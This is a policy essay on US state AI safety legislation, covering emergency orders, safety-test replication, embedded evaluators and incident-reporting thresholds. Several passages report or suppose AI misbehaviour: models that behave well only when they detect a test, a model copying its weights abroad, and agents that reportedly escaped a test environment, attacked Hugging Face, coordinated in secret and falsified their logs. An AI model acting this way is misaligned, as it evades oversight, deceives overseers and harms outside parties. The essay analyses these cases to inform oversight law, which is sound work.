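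Mowshowitz and Anthropic disagree about whether the model should stay on while a judge decides. Suppose the hearing takes ten days and the model earns $50 million a day, so switching it off needlessly would cost $500 million. If the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster in those ten days, leaving it on costs $1 billion on average, and Mowshowitz's approach of switching it off first is better. If the worst it could do is $1 billion of damage, leaving it on at the same odds costs only $1 million on average, and Anthropic's approach of waiting for the ruling is much better. Anthropic's draft uses a procedure suited to the smaller danger, but its threshold also covers the larger one.

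### Emergency orders and penalties in AB 1

California's AB 1 would let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or obtain information about one, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026). Newsweek reports that such orders could suspend a model's training, use or release. Bauer-Kahan told the magazine that the government would be able to shut models down "if the risks are too high", which sounds broader than responding to an incident. The bill's final wording matters because it could let the office act on risk alone, before anything goes wrong.

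| Text | What the state must show | Who decides | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, before August 2024 | A violation | A court | Penalties tied to training cost; shutdown or deletion of the model |
| SB 1047, as passed | For most penalties, a violation causing harm or imminent risk | A court | The same penalties; an injunction |
| SB 53 | A violation by a large developer | A court | A penalty of up to $1 million |
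| Anthropic's 2026 draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed catastrophe | A federal court | Blocking release or use |
| AB 1 | An incident, or possibly a high enough risk | The Office of Emergency Services | Suspending training, use or release |

Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it inside the company and before releasing it. The bill would define critical safety incidents more broadly and require developers to report them within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. It would also strengthen whistleblower protections. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that the bill would place independent auditors inside the companies.

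AB 1 would also reach more developers than SB 53. Mowshowitz notes that it lowers the compute threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of SB 53's. The strictest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever their revenue. The bill would therefore cover well-funded start-ups with no sales, which are exempt from most of SB 53. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, is a co-author and Attorney General Bonta is a sponsor, so it starts with more official backing than SB 1047 had.

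AB 1 also has a section on penalties, and its sponsors may change the sums before a vote. Whatever sums they choose, a company that cares only about money will obey a rule when obeying costs less than the penalty times the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 50 per cent, the penalty must exceed $400 million to make the company buy a $200 million safeguard. SB 53's maximum of $1 million would be too small even if officials caught every violation. Under SB 1047 as first written, a penalty of 10 per cent would have reached $400 million for a model trained with $4 billion of computing power. Bad publicity adds to any penalty, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

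Emergency orders depend less on such sums. A ten-day suspension of a model that earns $50 million a day costs its developer $500 million, and the developer can shorten the suspension by fixing the problem. A developer also cannot escape an order through bankruptcy, so a small laboratory has as much reason to comply as a large one. This is the main advantage of enforcement before harm over every version of liability, including Weil's.

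### What early action costs

Officials who act before harm occurs will sometimes stop safe models. Suppose they review 1,000 models, ten of which are dangerous. Their test catches nine of the ten but also flags a tenth of the 990 safe ones, so they block 108 models, of which 99 are safe. If each needless block costs $300 million in lost sales and delayed benefits, the mistakes add up to $29.7 billion. Blocking is then worthwhile only if the nine dangerous models would have done an average of more than $3.3 billion of damage each.

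Courts make mistakes too, but they have an accident to examine. When an official blocks a model before any harm occurs, nobody can tell whether a disaster would have followed. Voters will notice the cancelled product but may never notice a prevented pandemic, and an official may claim to have prevented one that was never coming. This makes it hard to learn from the decision, whether it was right or wrong.

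Giving officials discretion does harm even when they do not use it. After the takedown of Fable 5, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, both sceptical of AI regulation, warned that unexplained orders "will make companies slow-walk new models". R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes them comparing the threat of such orders to a sword hanging over every laboratory. Requiring approval in advance also has drawbacks. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* expects it to slow deployment, keep out new companies and concentrate power in regulators. Some people will wait longer for a useful medical tool, usually without knowing who is responsible for the delay.

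Rules set in advance do not always discourage research. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer note that courts sometimes blame careful companies for accidents, and that the risk of an unpredictable lawsuit discourages useful innovation. A regulator can reduce that risk by setting a clear standard beforehand and protecting companies that meet it from some or all liability. This argument supports a published standard, such as SB 53's requirement to follow a framework, more than it supports a power to suspend any model that worries an official. It also assumes that the regulator can write a good standard, which Anthropic doubted in 2024.

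Acting before harm occurs could also lead companies to look for fewer problems. If a frightening test result can lead to a suspension, an executive has a reason not to run the test, or to run it in a way that finds little. AB 1's compulsory risk assessments would partly prevent this, but assessors can still decide how hard to look. Paperwork can also crowd out safety work. A company that has to produce a document for every risk may assign its best engineers to writing documents, and an official with a thousand pages to read may miss the most important one. Liability has an advantage here because a court hearing a case after an accident does not judge the company by how much paperwork it produced.

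A mistaken order usually does more damage the stronger it is and the longer it lasts. A wrong order to hand over test records wastes a few days of work, while a wrong order to stop training may make a company lose its place in the market. Officials could therefore reasonably demand information on slight evidence, halt a model for a few days on moderate evidence, and halt it for longer only on strong evidence. Under federal workplace law, a judge can similarly issue an order against an imminent danger without first hearing from the employer, but the order lasts at most five days.

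### What "imminent" can mean

SB 1047 as amended, SB 53 and Anthropic's draft all use the word "imminent", with very different consequences. In SB 53, it determines only whether a developer has 24 hours or 15 days to report an incident. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains that the urgent reports go to a suitable authority, such as the police. A developer that reads the word too broadly there would only make an unnecessary urgent report. In Anthropic's draft, the word determines whether the government can block a model at all, so a court that read it narrowly could make the power nearly useless.

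In everyday English, an imminent event is about to happen. American law has used at least two wider meanings. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. The slower those procedures are, the further off the harm can be. Under federal waste law, the Supreme Court said in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the threat must exist now, but its effects may come later. A chemical leak can therefore count as imminent even if the chemicals will take several years to reach a town's water supply.

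Suppose a model copies its weights to rented servers abroad. Its developer deletes the copies it finds but can't be sure it has found them all. Nobody has been harmed yet, and the engineers think a surviving copy would need about a year to do serious damage, so the danger isn't imminent in the everyday sense. Under the workplace definition, it is imminent if a normal lawsuit would take longer than a year, as many do. Under the definition from waste law, it is already imminent, because surviving copies may exist now. A drafter who wants the word to cover such a case should define it, because a judge may otherwise choose the everyday sense.

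If a model has successfully hidden its aims, the attorney general has no test result or incident to show a judge, however the law defines the danger. But the state can check whether a developer has taken precautions. A fire inspector who finds the exits locked can close a theatre without predicting a fire. A legislature could let the state suspend a model if its developer has never tested it for dangerous abilities or cannot show that it can be shut down. Officials would then need to know which precautions matter. Anthropic raised this objection in 2024, but it is weakest for basic measures such as a working shutdown, which Newsom now wants for every frontier model.

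Even so, a developer could take every precaution on the list and still be deceived by its own model. SB 27's delay would still apply to that model, but it would also apply to every harmless one, and each wait would burden the developer.

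## Whether safety tests must be reproducible by outsiders

Almost every power to act before harm occurs depends on test results, apart from blanket limits such as SB 27's delay. Developers design most of the tests, run them and write up the findings, so a state that cannot check the results is relying on the company it regulates. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat each test. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not require such records.

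### Replication clauses in the state bills

SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, would have required developers to record their tests for critical harm in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep the records for as long as the model was in public use, plus five years. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used the same phrase but covered more tests, including any that a developer ran because its own safety framework called for them, even if they were for dangers not mentioned in the Act.

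Both clauses applied only "as and when reasonably possible". They did not require anyone to repeat a test, and they did not give outsiders a copy of the records or access to the model. In California, the yearly auditor could have seen unredacted material where the audit required it, and the attorney general could presumably have obtained the records in a lawsuit, but a university researcher would have had no right to them. The clauses would have been most useful after an accident, when an investigator could have rerun the developer's tests to check whether the company had reported them truthfully.

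SB 53 instead makes a large developer publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A company can meet the last requirement by stating that none did. New York then adopted the same approach. The bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January replaced the original article with one that has no replication clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that much of the new wording came from California. A developer must still keep for five years anything it redacts from a published document, but this rule does not cover the logs of a test that it summarised in one sentence.

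New York might be able to restore the duty without passing another law. The office that runs the Act may consider further reporting or publication requirements, which might include detailed test records. But a company could argue in court that legislators had just removed such a requirement.

In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 does not mention repeatable records. Her bill would send evaluators into the companies instead.

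| Text | Duty to keep repeatable test records | What it gives people outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, where reasonably possible | Redacted safety framework and audit report |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes, where reasonably possible, including tests under the company's own framework | Redacted safety framework |
| SB 53 | No | Framework, with summaries of assessments and results |
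| RAISE Act as amended | No | As SB 53 |
| AB 1 | None in its author's summary | Oversight by state-assigned evaluators |

### What it takes to repeat a test

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 4 of 40 hacking tasks. A university group gives the same model the same tasks, and it solves 26. Both reports could be honest if the developer allowed one attempt at each task and the university group allowed ten. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving any task on one attempt will solve about 4 of the 40 with one attempt at each, and about 26 with ten.

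The number of attempts is part of the computing budget, which is only one of the things that a second tester has to match:

- **The model version.** Companies often adjust a model after release without changing its name. They may also test a version with its safeguards removed, because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do, and outsiders normally have only the public version.
- **The prompts.** A model may fail a task when the instructions are vague and succeed when an expert breaks the task into steps.
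- **The tools.** A model that can run code and search the web will solve problems that defeat the same model without them.
- **The scoring.** Testers have to agree on whether a half-finished attack counts, and on who decides.
- **The computing budget.** More attempts, or more time to reason on each one, usually raise the score.

A written record can provide everything on this list except the model. This is the largest gap in the replication clauses, because a researcher with perfect records of a test on an unreleased version still could not rerun the test without access to that version.

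Even when everything matches, the second tester will rarely get the same score, since models choose their words partly at random. If a model's true success rate is 10 per cent, any score from 1 to 7 out of 40 would be unsurprising. Reproducing a test therefore means following the same procedure and getting a score that differs from the first by no more than chance could explain.

Reproducing a test's result does not show that the test measures real danger well. Anyone with the answer key can repeat a multiple-choice exam in virology, but a high score may show only that the model has absorbed some textbooks. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work, half of them with the model's help, measures the danger much more directly, but it is much harder to repeat because it needs new volunteers, a laboratory and several months. A legislature that insisted too strongly on repeatability might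 push companies towards exams. SB 1047 reduced this problem by requiring only that others be able to repeat the procedure, not that they get the same result.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Signatories agree to conduct rigorous evaluations that are internally valid (free of flaws that distort the result), externally valid (informative about behaviour outside the test) and reproducible. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched early and found nobody suitable. They send detailed results to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. Outside scientists would therefore have to trust the AI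 Office to check that the tests are reproducible.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

Repeatable tests are most useful when a failure is common enough to show up in them. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 per cent:

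(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were higher, the chance of 300 clean runs would have been less than 5 per cent.

The next table assumes that each run costs $100, an invented figure.

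| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | $3,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $30,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | $300 million |

If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester needs about 475 runs, instead of 300, to support the same claim of 1 per cent.

An upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate can be good enough for frequent, limited harms. Suppose criminals ask a chatbot for help with fraud 100,000 times a year, and each success costs a victim $500. After 300 clean tests, the developer can expect at most about 1,000 successes and $500,000 of losses a year, which it could afford to repay. Each real request is also another trial, so if the failure rate turns out to be higher than expected, the developer can correct the model after the early victims complain.

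The same 300 tests provide little assurance against a single irreversible loss of control. Suppose AI agents have 100,000 opportunities a year to escape, and one escape would be enough to cause extinction. A failure rate of 1 per cent would mean 1,000 escapes. To keep the yearly chance of an escape below 1 in 1,000, the failure rate must be below 1 in 100 million, and showing that would take 300 million clean runs at a cost of $30 billion. The developer could not safely improve its estimate by watching for escapes after release, because the first one would be enough to cause extinction.

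These numbers apply to tests of how often a model misbehaves. Tests of what a model can do need far fewer runs. If novices with a chatbot's help complete a dangerous laboratory procedure in 30 attempts out of 100, and novices without it never do, that is enough to show that the chatbot helps, without running a million trials. This is a good reason to write laws around particular abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking.

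The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose a developer writes ten scenarios and runs each 30 times without a failure. If the model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, the 300 runs count as only ten trials, and the highest plausible failure rate is 26 per cent. Outsiders could see that the developer's claim was too strong without repeating the test, but they would need a detailed record rather than a summary that mentions "300 clean runs".

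Outsiders who run the tests can tighten the estimate of the failure rate and catch false reports. If they run 300 new trials and also find no failures, the combined 600 trials lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.5 per cent. If a developer claims a clean record for a model that fails 5 per cent of the time, an outsider who runs only 100 trials has a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. At a true failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance drops to 63 per cent, so smaller discrepancies take more trials to detect reliably.

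### When a model recognises the test

A clean record is also evidence only about conditions like those of the test. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, whether because of their training or to protect aims of their own. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in all of those. Of 300 clean runs, only 30 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the highest plausible failure rate in such situations is nearly 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The tester doesn't know which 30 they are, and if the model recognises every test, none of the runs show this.

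Repeating a test exactly does not reduce this problem, because the model will get the same clues and probably produce the same reassuring result. Letting outsiders design different tests would be more useful, with scenarios that the developer did not think of and that look more like ordinary work. Outsiders need access to the model and permission to experiment on it to do this, and detailed records of the developer's own tests are only a starting point. Drafters who worry mainly about hidden aims should therefore give access priority over replication.

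### What detailed records give away

The materials outsiders need to repeat a dangerous test can also help attackers. For example, to judge whether a chatbot gives correct advice on growing a virus, examiners need a marking guide that contains the correct advice. Publishing the guide would give attackers much of the information the chatbot's filters are supposed to withhold. Publishing a list of prompts that got past those filters would also help attackers, at least until the developer has fixed the filters.

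Records can also reveal trade secrets. The software that lets a model use tools, or the amount of computing needed to get its best performance, may be valuable to a competitor. Some redactions made in the name of secrecy will protect real secrets and others will hide embarrassing results, and readers cannot tell which from the redacted record alone.

Published questions also stop working as a test once developers train on them. A model might answer 80 of 200 dangerous questions correctly, or 40 per cent. If its developer then trains it to get 60 of the 200 wrong, and it still answers 40 per cent of the other 140 correctly, its score falls to 56, or 28 per cent. The model looks safer, but an attacker whose question was not among the 60 gets as much help as before. A developer could do this by accident, since questions that circulate on the internet tend to end up in training data.

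Writing particular tests into a statute risks locking in methods that age quickly. A hacking test that was difficult in 2024 may be trivial for a model in 2026, and a company that had to keep running it would waste effort on a predictable result. The replication clauses largely avoided this problem because they let the developer choose the tests and only required a record of them. SB 1047 also required developers to re-evaluate their procedures every year. Officials who want to compare this year's model with last year's will still press companies to keep old tests, but a company can run the old and new versions of a test side by side for a year.

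Testers can prevent some of the leakage by publishing their method and a few sample questions while keeping the rest secret. Outsiders can then use the method to write new questions. If the model scores much higher or lower on the new questions, the developer has probably trained it on the old ones, deliberately or not.

### Who should see the details

Legislators have four main ways to let somebody check the tests without showing everything to everyone.

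| Remedy | Who could repeat the tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication with redactions | Anyone, if enough detail survives | The company decides what to black out |
| Disclosure to the state only | Officials | They also need staff, computers and access to the model |
| Accredited auditors | Auditors, usually hired by the company | The company can look for a lenient one |
| State-assigned embedded evaluators | Evaluators working inside the company | The public has to trust them |

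Redaction is the easiest way to protect sensitive details in a test report. SB 1047 allowed it where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The first RAISE Act added the privacy of employees and customers, and the amended Act permits redactions for cybersecurity and national security. The amended Act also requires a company to describe the character of each redaction and justify it. SB 53 has the same requirement, which the earlier texts lacked. But to repeat a test, another tester most needs details such as the prompts, tools and answer keys, which are also the most sensitive, so a biological test will often be impossible to repeat from a properly redacted report.

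**Disclosure to the state** lets officials see those details while keeping them from attackers and competitors. New York already uses this method for summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. Companies can file these summaries confidentially, the state's freedom of information law does not apply to the filings, and the office must limit access to authorised staff. Extending this to full test records would be legally simple. However, to examine the records, officials would need computers on which to run the tests and experts who could understand the records. A government archive of dangerous test material would also attract thieves.

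**Accredited auditors** could supply the expertise. *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) reported in June 2026 on proposed standards for independent assessments of AI systems. California now has two audit laws, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 813 creates government-credentialed auditors whom companies may choose to hire. If somebody later sues the company, the court can consider the audit, but the audit is not conclusive. The state has until 1 May 2027 to set the criteria for these auditors. AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems to register from 2029 and to meet standards of independence and reporting. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

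Massachusetts may go further. In July, its senators approved a clause under which outside evaluators would have to check the most powerful models for catastrophic dangers, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The House version of the same economic development bill has no such provision, and negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed by early December. The proposal will lapse unless both chambers pass the same text by 5 January 2027.

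CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as auditing AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to accept a weak test. SB 1047 tried to counter this by forbidding auditors to knowingly make material misrepresentations and allowing penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations. Such penalties deter lying better than they deter lax auditing, because an auditor who never asks for a different test has not misrepresented anything.

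AB 1 would have the state assign **embedded evaluators** to large frontier developers, so a company could not choose a friendly one. Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that models would be "independently evaluated at every step—from development to deployment". If the final law gives enough access, an evaluator inside the company could watch a test, run it again on the same version of the model, and try variations that the company had not planned. This would solve most of the practical problems of replication. It would also give officials independent evidence before they used the bill's emergency powers.

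Other industries have used similar arrangements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants and moves them after at most seven years to keep them from growing too loyal to the people they inspect. Banking shows why that precaution matters. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review led by the finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the New York Fed's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

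AI evaluators might be especially vulnerable to this, because few people have the skills and the laboratories want to hire them. In a Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues ask California to strengthen independent evaluation. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves are normal in a small field and can spread useful knowledge. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a company next year may be reluctant to delay its most important product. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would a waiting period before they could join a company they had inspected.

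Embedding a state evaluator in the company also doesn't, by itself, help outside scientists. If the evaluator reports that a model passed, the public has to trust the state instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is competent and free to object. A legislature could combine embedding with outside replication by requiring the company to keep records detailed enough to repeat its tests, letting the embedded evaluator see all of them, and having a second team repeat a random sample of the tests each year. The second team would probably catch an evaluator who had stopped checking, and would need access to only a small part of the dangerous material.

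### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) explains the complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that the law requires. In it, the company said it would assess each new model for four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers, each requiring particular safeguards.

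OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the accompanying reports gave a tier for any of the four dangers. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that companies may choose their own rules under SB 53, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older, internal Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for its hacking ability. The company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer document explains how its practices match specific legal requirements. The Midas Project answers that the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control, although OpenAI's models had broken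 out of a test environment that summer.

OpenAI's reply is fairly persuasive on hacking, where the public got a clear rating under a different name, but weak on loss of control, where there seems to have been no equivalent rating to publish. Either OpenAI never assigned a tier for loss of control, which seems to depart from its framework, or it assigned one privately and will have to explain why the published summaries left it out. Harmful manipulation is not among SB 53's catastrophic risks, though the duty to follow the framework may still cover it. A court could also accept OpenAI's view that the newer document only describes how existing practices fit the law. At SB 53's maximum penalty, three violations would cost only $3 million.

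The Midas Project could make this complaint without test records because anyone can compare a promise on a company's website with the reports that followed. A published tier would have been much harder to check. If OpenAI had placed Astra in the lowest tier for loss of control, outsiders would have seen only a number from one to three, and couldn't have told whether the company had tested 300 different scenarios or ten. An evaluator working inside the company could have found out, and would also have known whether anyone there had assigned a tier at all.

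## What it costs to confuse the two

With both SB 1047 and SB 53, people confused the harm they feared with the harm that the text defined. In 2024, California legislators argued over SB 1047 without agreeing on whether it was about extinction. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test. Many people had supported SB 53 as an early warning of such failures, but officials decided that the event fell outside the law, so California had no incident report. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published promises only with the company's own reports.

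### One bill, opposite complaints

In June 2024, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened their analysis of SB 1047 with a letter in which AI company employees warned of human extinction and also mentioned inequality, manipulation and misinformation. When the staff summed up the bill's merits, they repeated only the words about extinction and called the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of that danger. A few lines later, they assured legislators that its requirements were "not onerous" and broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

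These descriptions are hard to reconcile. Recommending the bill because companies say they already do most of what it requires is odd if California meant it to prevent extinction, but sensible if it was meant to prevent a $500 million cyberattack. A legislator who read only the analysis could have thought the bill had either purpose.

Senator Wiener, the bill's author, wrote that existential risks were not its focus, and Lawrence Lessig, one of its best-known defenders, wrote that they were not its "direct concern". Opponents didn't accept this. Eight members of Congress from California told Governor Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them "science fiction", as Pho recounts in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The economist James Broughel objected instead that the bill would not reduce existential risk at all.

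Critics thus accused the same bill of focusing too much on extinction and of doing nothing about it. Both accusations could be true, because the first is about the bill's rationale and the second is about the duties it imposes.

SB 1047's text gives little support to the charge that it was a doomsday law. Its triggers were mass casualties or $500 million of damage from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime, and some of these harms, such as an attack on a power grid, do not require superintelligence. The word "hypothetical" was fairer in 2024, since the committee's staff described the bill as aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But that description concerns when the harm might come, not its size, and other laws also address future harms, as California's building codes do for earthquakes.

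Opponents did have reason to suspect that fear of extinction was the real motive, because one of the bill's sponsors was the sister group of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the best-known public statement on extinction from AI. That motive explains why the sponsor wanted a law, but it would not have helped a company work out what the bill required.

Broughel's complaint has more support in the bill's text. SB 1047 set no limit on the pace of AI research, so a laboratory could have moved towards superintelligence as fast as its budget allowed. By the time the bill passed, most of its penalties also depended on harm or an imminent threat, and such penalties are no use against extinction. But "at all" goes too far. Developers would have had to secure their models against theft and escape, build a way to shut them down before training began, and report dangerous autonomous behaviour.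 Each requirement would have made at least one route to a permanent loss of control harder, or given some warning of it. Nobody can say how much the requirements would have reduced the risk, and Broughel had no better grounds for assuming they would do nothing than the committee's staff had for calling the framework strong.

Wiener and Lessig's account therefore fits the bill's text best. It was less satisfying to people who supported the bill because they feared extinction, and they would have needed a different bill to get what they wanted.

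### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing internally had left their test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. According to Mission Local's summary of an independent report by the research group METR, about 1,200 agents, each a separately running copy of a model, found a message board where they left notes for one another, and 700 of them joined the attack. They also falsified parts of their own activity logs.

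The public knows most of this because OpenAI was willing to disclose it. The company noticed irregular activity in May, but it let METR and another group, Redwood Research, investigate for only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought they had done a good job, but pointed out that their report hardly discussed the company's mistakes.

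On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### Tracing the threshold through the statute

SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The July 2025 draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed before its hearing that month, described the same four more broadly.

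| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | The break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them | Any case | Only if it causes death or injury | No reported theft |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 casualties or $1 billion | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Far smaller |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or injury | Control lost, nobody hurt |
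| A model deceiving its developer to evade controls | Any case outside a test designed to provoke it | The same, but only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Falsified logs; the increase in risk is arguable |

Most people would call the event a loss of control, but the enacted clause on loss of control does not apply because an attack on a company's servers causes no bodily injury. The damage was also far below $1 billion.

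The clause on deception fits much better. Agents that falsify their logs are deceiving the people who rely on those logs to monitor them. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so it could not easily argue that the test was meant to provoke false records. The remaining question is whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that hundreds of agents that escape together, attack a company and hide the evidence have demonstrated most of the skills needed for a far larger attack. Snow evidently disagreed, or did not think this clause was relevant. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is more cautious, writing in her summary of AB 1 that it is unclear whether the incident met the threshold.

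The case for a report seems stronger than Snow's flat answer suggests. But the developer is the first to decide whether to report, normally within 15 days and with advice from its own lawyers. Since the penalty is at most $1 million, it has little reason to choose an interpretation that requires it to report bad news to the state.

The July 2025 draft would have left much less to argue about. Hugging Face presumably had to pay for investigation and repairs, which looks like damage to "rights in money or property". The falsified logs would have counted without proof of added risk.

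Legislators had rewritten these clauses by 5 September 2025. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the change among amendments intended "to address opposition concerns", and describes it as limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". That description fits the change to stolen weights, which now count only if someone dies or is hurt, but it is less exact for the other changes. The July draft already required harm from a loss of control, and the amendment removed financial harm from the harms that count. Deception now counts only if it adds risk, but it doesn't have to cause harm. For Hugging Face, the most important amendment was probably the removal of the wording about money and property.

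The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped whistleblower protection for contractors. They also removed independent audits, which would not have helped in 2026 because they would have started only in 2030. In another change, Wiener told his colleagues at a hearing, companies would send their assessments of internally used models to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence and would no longer have to publish them, according to a transcript on CalMatters' website.

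### Three versions of a better trigger

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The bill's text supports him fairly well. It defined a safety incident by increased risk, whether or not anyone was injured. The ways it listed for an incident to occur included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and the critical failure of technical controls, both of which happened here. The attorney general would still have had to show that the event "demonstrably" increased the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage, so OpenAI could have raised much the same argument as under SB 53.

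SB 1047 would also have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, so officials might have heard from the company before its agents attacked Hugging Face. That depends on whether the May activity was serious enough to count as an incident, which the outside investigators could not examine. To prevent the attack, officials would also have needed to understand the report and act on it.

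In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" improves on SB 53 because an incident would count before it caused damage. But the definition applies only when an outside organisation is at risk. If agents left secret messages and falsified logs inside OpenAI's own systems, that might not qualify until they threatened another organisation, and a warning would be most useful at the earlier stage.

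Some people doubt OpenAI's motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and quotes the technology executive Darren Kimura, who thinks competitors may struggle to absorb costs that OpenAI can afford. He may be right, but a rule that benefits OpenAI can still be a good idea.

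AB 1 goes further than OpenAI's request. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, it defines incidents broadly enough to cover the summer's break-outs, and its deadlines of 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at risk, are much shorter than SB 53's. If a developer had discovered the trouble on 26 June, the first day the investigators examined, and it had counted as an incident, SB 53 would have allowed the developer to wait until 11 July to report it, two days before the end of the investigators' 18-day window. AB 1 would have required the report by 27 June.

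A report written in a day will contain mistakes, but SB 53 already lets developers file an amended report when they learn more. AB 1 also has political support beyond its sponsors. Newsom's November recommendations call for wider incident reporting, and according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office.

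### Duties that are too heavy or too light

Legislators who confuse the two harms may impose duties out of proportion to the harm named in the law. A sponsor who fears extinction might require very expensive safeguards for any model that could cause $1 billion of damage, and a company whose model could do no worse than that would pay too much for safety. There is little direct evidence of this, because the strictest Californian bill never took effect. The closest evidence is OpenAI's account, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, that the security it added voluntarily after the break-in caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

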